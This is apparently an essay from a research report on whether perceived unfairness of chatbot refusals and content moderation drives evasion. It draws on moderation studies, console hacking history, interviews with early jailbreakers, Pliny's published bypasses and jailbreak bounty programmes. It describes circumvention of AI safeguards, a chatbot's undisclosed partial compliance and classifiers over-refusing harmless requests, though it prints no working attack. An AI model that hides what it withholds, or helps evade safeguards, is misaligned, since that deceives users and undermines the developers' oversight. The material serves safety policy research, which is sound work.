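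Several of the creators resented the work of evading the rules, and one complained of spending more time dodging the moderation system than making useful videos. A few doubted that TikTok secretly hid videos, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

These accounts fit Tyler's theory, because the creators objected to penalties that did not match the published rules. But a sex educator whose videos keep disappearing needs some way to publish them, whether or not they resent TikTok. A mistaken penalty creates both a grievance and a practical problem, and we can't tell from the interviews which one led creators to evade moderation.

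Zhang and Quan-Haase interviewed 19 feminist activists who used the Chinese platforms Weibo and Zhihu. The activists disagreed with the censorship itself, but many of their complaints were about how the platforms enforced it. Twelve said the criteria were unclear. One said that the platform blocked the Chinese word for rape but allowed its initials, which everybody understood, and that abuse aimed at feminists often stayed up. The researchers analysed the interviews using reactance theory, but these complaints are about neutrality, and Tyler's theory also predicts that a perceived lack of neutrality weakens obedience.

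Only two of the activists expressed outright anger. One said that it "fuels my desire to express myself even more fiercely". Others felt afraid or powerless, and became more cautious. They worried most about losing their accounts, which would have cut them off from other activists. A sense of injustice may therefore produce more evasion only where the expected penalty, F, is low. It is usually low with chatbots, so users angered by a refusal have less reason to hold back.

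Many of the activists evaded the censorship directly, with VPNs, disguised words or screenshots sent to friends. Four resisted indirectly by giving their own meaning to "positive energy", an official slogan that the state uses to discourage criticism. One of them helped organise an exhibition of survivors' stories in that spirit. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot user may be posting a screenshot that mocks the refusal, which would not appear in a count of jailbreaks.

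Both studies chose people who were still resisting. Klug, Steen and Yurechko found creators by searching TikTok for disguised words, and Zhang and Quan-Haase recruited people active in feminist campaigns. Neither study can show how many people thought the rules were unfair but gave up, or how many evaded rules they thought were fair.

### When platforms explain themselves

In a randomised experiment on Facebook, users whose posts had broken the rules were less likely to break them again if they received a message about the rules and how the company enforced them. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) found a similar pattern in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal had fewer posts removed afterwards.

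Explanations also seem to improve people's opinion of the decision. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why their posts were removed. Those who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

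However, an explanation may work simply by telling people what the rule is. Katsaros and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who had broken a rule in the previous 30 days. A quarter thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or were not sure, although Twitter had just told them they had broken one. A third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. Katsaros and colleagues also cite a study in which displaying the rules on a Reddit science forum made newcomers more likely to follow them, even though the newcomers had no grievance that the notice could have reduced.

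Explaining a refusal will probably change less behaviour than explaining why a post was removed. Someone who broke a rule by mistake can stop once they know the rule, but a person who jailbreaks a chatbot after a refusal already knows that the request is unwelcome. An explanation can also help users evade the refusal by showing them exactly which part of the request to change. One of the circumvention providers described earlier kept its error messages vague for this reason.

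In the Twitter survey, Katsaros and colleagues asked people how fair the process had been, separately from measuring their knowledge of the rules. They then checked Twitter's records for the next 90 days, in which 22% of the respondents broke a rule again. People who had found the process fairer were less likely to do so, but the link was weak. The paper gives the standardised coefficient as −0.05 in one place and −0.07 in another. With either figure, someone whose fairness rating was one standard deviation above average would be only two or three percentage points less likely to break a rule again. The full model, which included past violations, explained 3% of the variation in repeat violations.

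People's sense of fairness depended less on whether they agreed with Twitter's decision than on how Twitter had handled it. Of the seven aspects of treatment in the survey, feeling respected had the strongest link with later behaviour, though even that link was weak. This is slight evidence against the refusals that most of the models in Li and colleagues' test preferred, which tell users that the request is wrong instead of citing a policy.

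The respondents were not typical rule-breakers. Only 5.6% of those who saw the invitation started the survey, and people whom Twitter had already banned for worse behaviour could not take part. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't establish cause.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. It counted an unusually high rate of further removals as resistance, a sharp fall in posting as self-censorship, and neither as compliance. Users complied most after a bot removed their post, which is mildly encouraging for chatbots because it suggests that people do not especially resent a machine's decision. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. However, moderators did not choose their words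 at random, and only 33 of the 480 wording effects tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

All these results share a major weakness. Platforms count only the violations they detect, so a user who learns to disguise forbidden posts looks the same as one who has stopped writing them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether an explanation encourages disguise or compliance. The TikTok creators, whose disguises kept their videos online, would have counted as compliant.

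### How people react to a chatbot's refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a refusal or the reason for the request has more effect on how people feel. They had 480 people in the United States rate eight responses each, for 3,840 ratings in total. The requests were neutrally worded but involved dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each request came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, someone asking about experiments with household chemicals might be a science teacher planning a lesson or a person hoping to cause harm.

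The chatbot gave one of five kinds of response. It could answer in full, refuse flatly, refuse with a reason, or refuse and suggest a safer topic. It could also comply partially, by giving general information and leaving out useful details without saying so. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Would use again |
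|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with another suggestion | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Direct refusals did worst on every measure. Giving a reason raised the rating for ethical appropriateness by almost a point but lowered frustration by only about half a point. People apparently thought explained refusals were more appropriate but weren't much happier to receive them, which gives some support to both theories.

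The style of the response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's motive accounted for only 0.04%. But the figure for motive is an average over full answers and refusals. A bad motive makes a full answer seem less justified and a refusal seem more justified, so the two effects partly cancel out.

The effect of justification is clearer when only refusals are compared. Zheng and colleagues write that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to being refused. But their regression estimates the effect of a mismatch between motive and response separately, and adding that effect back reverses the result for most kinds of refusal. Participants rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate, and were about 0.5 points less frustrated by it, when they had a malicious motive than when they had a harmless one. With partial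 compliance, the motive made little difference.

This is close to a test of perceived legitimacy, because the request and the refusal stayed the same while the justification for refusing changed. An unjustified refusal annoyed people more, but only by half a point. Frustration was almost three points higher after a direct refusal than after a full answer, so most of the annoyance came from not getting the answer.

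The participants were role-playing and had no personal need for the answers. They saw one response to each request and could not try again, so the experiment measured attitudes, not evasion. Frustration might equally lead someone to rephrase a request or to close the window.

Partial compliance may work partly because people don't notice that the chatbot has refused. Participants saw it as far more compliant than any open refusal. This fits Roberts's account of friction, in which people are less likely to fight a restriction they can't see. But a hidden restriction is hard to reconcile with procedural justice, and it can make people angrier when they find out, as Anthropic learned from its plan to give some Fable 5 users weaker help without telling them.

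Nahar and colleagues found that explanations helped only when refusals were rare. They also found that refusing did not make a system seem more careful, since participants rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to refusals based on a rule. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users either escalating or stopping when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word in sensitive conversations. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines refusals in conversations about mental health, argues that a person's experience of a refusal begins before the conversation does. If so, a well-worded explanation may not help someone who already distrusts the company.

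### Does the grievance come first?

People who evade a rule often say that it is unfair, but they may have evaded it because they wanted something and found the justification later. This is a particular problem for the interviews with TikTok creators and Chinese activists, who were explaining past choices to a sympathetic listener.

Strong demand can also lead users both to complain about a refusal and to evade it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users badly want a refused story and 100 hardly care. Among the keen users, 60 call the refusal unfair and 50 evade it, while among the others, 20 call it unfair and 10 evade it. Within each group, users who call the refusal unfair are no more likely to evade it than those who don't.

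| Invented figures | Call the refusal unfair | Call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 60 | 40 |
| Keen users who evade | 30 | 20 |
| Other users | 20 | 80 |
| Other users who evade | 2 | 8 |
| Share of all users who evade | 40% | 23% |

A survey of these 200 people would find far more evasion among those who thought the refusal unfair, even though that opinion caused none of it. The weak correlation in the Twitter data could have arisen the same way, because a record of past violations only roughly measures how much someone wants to post forbidden things.

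Someone whose harmless question is refused by mistake has a real grievance, but also a better chance of success on a second try, because a small change of wording may show that the request is allowed. They may retry because they feel wronged or because they expect it to work. Fixing the over-refusal would remove both reasons, so a fall in retries afterwards would not show that a sense of unfairness had caused them.

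The Facebook experiment avoids most of these problems because people were randomly chosen to receive the message. It supports the claim that messages about rules can change behaviour. But people who break a posting rule differ from people who want a chatbot's answer, and the message may have taught them the rule as well as making it seem fairer.

### An experiment on retries

A company could test the claim for chatbots by randomising the explanation users get for a refusal, keeping the rule fixed, and recording what they do next. One group would see a bare refusal, a second would see the same refusal with a reason, and a third would get the reason and a working way to appeal. A fourth would get the refusal with a moral lecture about as long as the reason. The model and its filters would have to treat later requests the same way in every group, so that no group had a better chance of succeeding.

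The reason given for a refusal should describe the rule's purpose, not the words that triggered it. Otherwise, a user might retry more often because the explanation improved their chance of success, and the company would wrongly attribute the retries to resentment.

Keeping each account on one version would make sense, since people may react differently to their tenth refusal than to their first. Many people try again in a new conversation, so the company would also have to follow each account across conversations, which Kireyev could not do. It would need to count retries of allowed requests separately, because a user who corrects a misunderstanding isn't evading anything. It would also need a separate count of cancelled subscriptions and long absences, which might mean that users had moved to a rival.

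The experiment would have to be large. If 20% of users normally retry and a fair explanation lowers this to 18%, an effect about as small as the one on Twitter, the company would need roughly 6,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A university laboratory would struggle to recruit that many people who actually want refused material, but a large chatbot service could do it easily.

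If the reason and the appeal reduced retries, Tyler's theory would gain support. If they made no difference but the lecture increased retries, reactance would look more important. If all four groups behaved alike, the company could conclude that desire and effort mattered much more than the wording. It could also ask a random sample of each group how fair the refusal was, to check that the wording had changed opinions. It shouldn't ask everyone, because the question might make people feel wronged.

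Researchers could run a cheaper but less reliable version of this study using existing logs. Nearly identical requests sometimes get a curt refusal and sometimes an explained one. Researchers could match these requests, as Kireyev did to compare refusals with answers, and compare how often users tried again after each kind of refusal.

The results for refused love scenes might not hold for refused requests about weapons. Most people already accept the reason for a dangerous-capability refusal, so explaining it would change few minds, and someone intent on harm is unlikely to care how politely the company refuses. An explanation could help people whom a safeguard stops by mistake, such as a nurse asking about a blood test, but a quick appeal that works would help them more than a better-worded refusal.

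## Does a sense of grievance bring skilled people to the evaders' side?

Most people who resent a refusal could not defeat a company's best safeguards. The few who could may have an outsized effect, because others can copy what they publish. If a restriction blocks something that most people find acceptable, a skilled person can break it openly and expect thanks. People with worse motives can then use the same method. In terms of the earlier rule, the skilled person has little moral reluctance, M, and publishing the method reduces the effort, E, for everyone. Fewer skilled people should be willing to help break a restriction that is seen as protecting others.

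Game consoles offer a long record for checking this. Manufacturers often sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games, so they lock the machines to run only approved software. The lock stops pirates from playing copied games, but it also stops owners from installing Linux, a free operating system, or running "homebrew", programs that hobbyists write for themselves.

### Who breaks consoles, and why?

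Microsoft's first Xbox was cheap and similar to an ordinary PC. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, argues that using the same security system to block Linux, homebrew and piracy gave Microsoft three sets of opponents who otherwise had little in common. Hackers broke the Xbox before either of its rivals, the GameCube and the PlayStation 2. Steil writes that Linux enthusiasts had left the PlayStation 2 alone because Sony officially supported Linux on it. But Steil also accepts that the Xbox may have been broken first because it had the weakest security. For example, its check on the start-up software did not work.

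The hacking group fail0verflow made the argument more generally at a conference in December 2010. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), their slide deck, lists 13 locked devices, why hackers broke each one, and what happened next. Hackers broke 12 of them at least partly to run Linux or homebrew, and ten of those 12 breaks led to piracy or free pay TV.

The thirteenth device was the PlayStation 2, which the group listed as broken for piracy. So pirates could break a device without the Linux enthusiasts, although the slides don't show how long it took them.

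The hackers were also judging their own motives. An earlier version of the list appears in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 blog post, and many commenters there did not believe that piracy was a side effect. Several pointed out that the first successful attack on the Xbox 360 altered its disc drive purely to play copied games. Another replied that the list covered only the later, separate hack that allowed homebrew. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have written a console hack said that it was meant for piracy and that its anti-piracy features were legal cover.

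Homebrew also seems to have had a small following. By fail0verflow's figures, about a million people used its Homebrew Channel, a program for running homebrew on Nintendo's Wii, compared with 73 million consoles sold (about 1.4%). If the hypothesis is right, a small group with a respectable aim can still do most of the technical work that benefits a much larger group.

### Sony takes Linux off the PlayStation 3

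The PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 with an option to install Linux, and nobody broke its security for more than three years. In September 2009, Sony released a slimmer model without the option. George Hotz, already famous for hacking the iPhone, broke into a protected layer of the older model in January 2010, but this did not defeat the whole security system. In April, Sony released an update that removed Linux from older consoles too. Owners who declined the update lost online features.

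In August 2010, an Australian company announced a USB device that let the PlayStation 3 run both homebrew and copied games. In a December talk, fail0verflow showed how to work out the private keys that Sony used to mark software as genuine. The group said its motive was the removal of Linux, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that within four days of the talk, Hotz had published the console's root key and invited manufacturers who wanted a secure console to get in touch.

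By the usual count, the PlayStation 3 went four years before it was hacked. In its slides, fail0verflow noted that hackers broke it only "after it was closed" and revised the figure to 12 months, which is no longer than the Xbox 360 lasted. *Playstation 3 Hacking* goes further and predicts that nobody would ever have broken the console if Sony had kept Linux, a claim that can't be checked.

The order of events only partly fits the hypothesis. A company sold the first device that opened the console to piracy, and hobbyists with a more respectable aim then reused its method to get Linux running again. Hotz's motive is also unclear. Some commenters on the blog post thought the loss of Linux on the slim model had prompted the attack, while others thought Hotz wanted to be first. One said that Hotz had used the Linux option to find the flaw, and that Sony removed the option to stop others from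 doing the same. If so, an official outlet like the Linux option can also help attackers find flaws.

Fail0verflow's own regrets are the clearest evidence that pirates benefit. In *Console Hacking 2015*, the group recalls that pirates on the Wii were "riding on the coattails of homebrew". Pirates were almost the only people who used the PlayStation 3 exploits it released. For the PlayStation 4, it decided to publish its work on Linux but keep the exploits private, since Linux is no use to someone who wants to run copied games.

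Skilled people can therefore notice who ends up using their work and change what they release. Their restraint has limits, though. When fail0verflow found a flaw in the Nintendo Switch, the group was again wary of helping pirates, but published because several other people had already found the same flaw.

### Developer mode on the Xbox One

Some hackers put this hypothesis to Microsoft themselves in 2007. A group had found a flaw in the Xbox 360 and reported it to the company before publishing. In a comment on Bunnie Studios' *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft* (2007), Andrew "bunnie" Huang, who had broken the first Xbox, describes urging Microsoft's security designers to use separate protections for piracy, cheating and unapproved software, known as homebrew, so that allowing homebrew wouldn't also allow copied games. Huang warned that people would attack every new console until Microsoft allowed homebrew,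 and that the next attackers might be less considerate.

Some fans called Huang a traitor for helping to fix the flaw. Huang replied that publishing it without warning would have brought a legal crackdown on homebrew, and added that few people had seemed interested in the homebrew that the flaw made possible.

Microsoft did later offer an outlet, a mode that turns an ordinary Xbox One into a development machine. Windows Central's *Xbox Dev Mode turns any Xbox One console into a development kit* (2016) recalls that Microsoft promised this before the console's launch in November 2013. Tuttle (2016) announced the feature on Microsoft's Xbox site on 30 March 2016. According to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*, anyone with a developer account can use the mode, but shop-bought games won't run in it. This separation is much like the one Huang had asked for.

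No one publicly defeated the Xbox One's core security until March 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a hack that works only on the original 2013 model. Kotaku's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026) repeats a suggestion by the YouTube channel Modern Vintage Gamer that developer mode had removed most people's reason to try. Developer mode let owners install emulators, which run games made for older machines. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) notes that some in the community thought hacking the console was unnecessary.

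The hardware is at least as good an explanation. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Microsoft engineer Chen (2019) credits a design that trusts nothing outside the main chip, not even the console's own memory. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports that Microsoft wanted a hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that piracy would not pay. According to TechSpot (2026), Gaasedelen had to build special instruments and disturb the chip's power supply twice at exactly the right moments. Anyone repeating this has to solder parts to their own console, so Gaasedelen's success has not made E small for everyone else.

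The dates also favour the hardware explanation. The Xbox One had already gone 28 months without being hacked when Microsoft introduced developer mode, although the promise of one may have persuaded some hobbyists to wait. fail0verflow had Linux running on the PlayStation 4 after about 25 months. Kotaku considers the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016, but Chen said in 2019 that nobody had cracked it for piracy or cheating. If Chen was right, a console with no developer mode had also kept pirates out for nearly six years, which would make an outlet for hobbyists look less important.

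Hackers may also have had little reason to attack the Xbox One. The PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one, and *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that Microsoft's best defence was that too few people cared about the console. Lack of attention had earlier protected the GameCube, which went unhacked for 12 months despite weak security because hackers were busy with the original Xbox.

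Developer mode did not end the attacks either. ConsoleMods' *Xbox One:Scene History* lists years of smaller discoveries, including one that gave users extra powers inside developer mode. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* describes a later break that gave users control of the part of the system that developer mode already opens, and did not allow piracy. Some skilled people will attack a system even when they have a permitted way in. The consoles as a whole suggest that an outlet like developer mode can divert some of the effort, but we can't tell how much, because no manufacturer sold the same console with and without such an outlet at the same time.

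### Helpers against censorship

Censorship circumvention has far more open support than console hacking. University researchers study how censors recognise forbidden traffic and publish ways to hide it. Volunteers run the computers that carry Tor traffic. The organisations that Xue and colleagues interviewed can apply for grants, which suppliers of piracy tools could not expect to receive.

Other people also benefit from this work. Tor carries traffic for drug markets as well as for dissidents, and its volunteers accept this because they think the dissidents matter more. Few would volunteer for a network used only to buy drugs.

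Restrictions that protect people also have skilled opponents. Spammers put a great deal of ingenuity into beating spam filters, and they don't need to feel wronged to do it for money. So the grievance hypothesis can at most predict a shortage of unpaid, public helpers for dangerous requests. It doesn't apply to the criminals who buy and sell bypasses.

### What early jailbreakers wanted

*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) is based on interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked them to suggest others. Participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who managed inventory on a cannabis farm. Some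 worked for Microsoft or Google.

Inie and colleagues report that their participants' main motives were curiosity and fun, followed to some extent by concern about the harm that models might do. Resentment of the companies' rules was not among the main motives. In *LLM red teamers*, a news article about the study, Dolan (2025) adds that none of the participants wanted to hurt anyone or profit from their discoveries. Many thought they were doing a public service by finding weaknesses before criminals did. They shared prompts and built on each other's discoveries, mostly on Twitter, Reddit and Discord.

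Participants in the study by Inie and colleagues saw the companies more as unpaid testers would than as opponents would. The study describes a few prominent users whose public collections of jailbreaks became a resource for developers, who badly needed such testers. One participant worried that if developers made false answers too rare, people would stop looking for them. Another complained that people were squabbling over whether to worry about racist bots or murderous ones when nobody knew how to prevent either.

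This is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Skilled people didn't need a grievance to join in large numbers, because the problem was new and interesting. But their work, including jailbreak templates, was just as available for others to copy as if anger had motivated it.

The sample is unlikely to have included many criminals, who have good reason not to discuss their methods in public or on video. Inie and colleagues' working definition also requires people to share results "for the benefit of model development and public knowledge", which excludes anyone who attacks models for private gain. The study is therefore a good account of why people joined a public hobby in its first weeks, but a poor guide to people who attack models in general. One interviewee also later helped to analyse the interviews.

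It also describes a time when skill mattered less. Inie told Dolan that anyone with a computer and a good command of language could hack any language model. By 2026, government experts needed hours to defeat the best safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks. Which side the experts take matters much more once most people can't get past a refusal themselves.

### Pliny and the bypass he kept back

The best-known public jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, publishes bypasses for new models and calls this "liberation". The word makes the grievance explicit by presenting refusals as a wrong done to users, or even to the model. In July 2026, however, Pliny said he was withholding one bypass so that it could go through disclosure, in which a company is told about a flaw before the public. He said he feared that publishing it could lead to bans on models.

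The evidence for both the bypass and the reason for withholding it is Pliny's own account. If his stated reason was sincere, he withheld the bypass to protect general access to powerful models from the reaction that publication might cause, not because he accepted that the company had a right to its rule. Huang gave much the same reason in 2007 for reporting the Xbox 360 flaw.

This suggests that a person who objects to restrictions may still withhold a way around them if releasing it would bring tighter ones, which the simple hypothesis doesn't account for. But this reason for withholding a method applies only if the person believes the harm or the political response will be serious, so it wouldn't apply to a bypass that produces only rude poems.

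### Paying people to report bypasses

Companies can also reward skilled people for reporting what they find. In a bounty programme described in early 2025, Anthropic invited testers to attack a prototype of its classifiers for rewards of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

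In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of participants' time, and most of them received nothing. People who wanted only money could have found steadier work, so the challenge or the chance of recognition must have attracted many of the participants.

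This makes secrecy terms a drawback. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. It chose participants from applicants and people it invited, and required them to sign an agreement to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. OpenAI had an obvious reason for secrecy, since a published success might help someone make a weapon. But the agreement also removed the public credit that independent jailbreakers usually work for.

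Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester values public credit for a discovery at $10,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being the first to win a $25,000 prize. That chance is worth $5,000 on average, so if entering means giving up the credit, publishing the method is more attractive. If the company lets the tester describe the discovery after fixing the flaw, the tester can have the credit and the chance at the prize, and reporting is the better choice. Raising the prize instead would have the same effect only if the company more than doubled it.

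Testers have also complained that companies can punish them for looking for flaws. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers organised an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing from account bans and legal threats. More than a hundred people signed it. The letter shows that the complaint was common among researchers, but it doesn't show how many people gave up testing or published their findings without telling the company. A company could learn more by asking people why they declined an invitation to test, and by checking whether they later release bypasses elsewhere.

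### Access for people with a good reason

The early biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocked people such as researchers with ordinary scientific questions, whose grievance could make evasion seem justified. Vetted access is meant to remove their need for a bypass, which gives them less reason to look for one. A bounty gives skilled people who find a bypass a reason to report it.

This is harder for an AI company than it was for Microsoft. Console hobbyists wanted to run their own programs, while the lock protected games. With developer mode, Microsoft could therefore open one part of the machine to anyone with a developer account and keep the games locked. A virologist may want the same information that a biology classifier is meant to withhold. The AI company can't give that information to everybody, so it has to decide whom to trust.

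Any such decision leaves some people out. A large laboratory can easily show a legitimate purpose, but a student or an independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. Rejection could give them a stronger grievance than the original refusal did, especially if the company gives no reason or chance to appeal. Procedural justice theory predicts this, but nobody has tested it on these programmes.

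Scientists with no official way past a model's refusals may find a programmer to help them, as users of the platform that rerouted requests Claude refused did. Their annoyance gave the platform's developer a reason to build a way around the refusals, but the developer also had customers to keep, so we can't separate the effect of grievance from that of business. Wider vetted access might have won over some of those scientists. It would not have helped with the proposal to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, because a careful reviewer should also have refused it.
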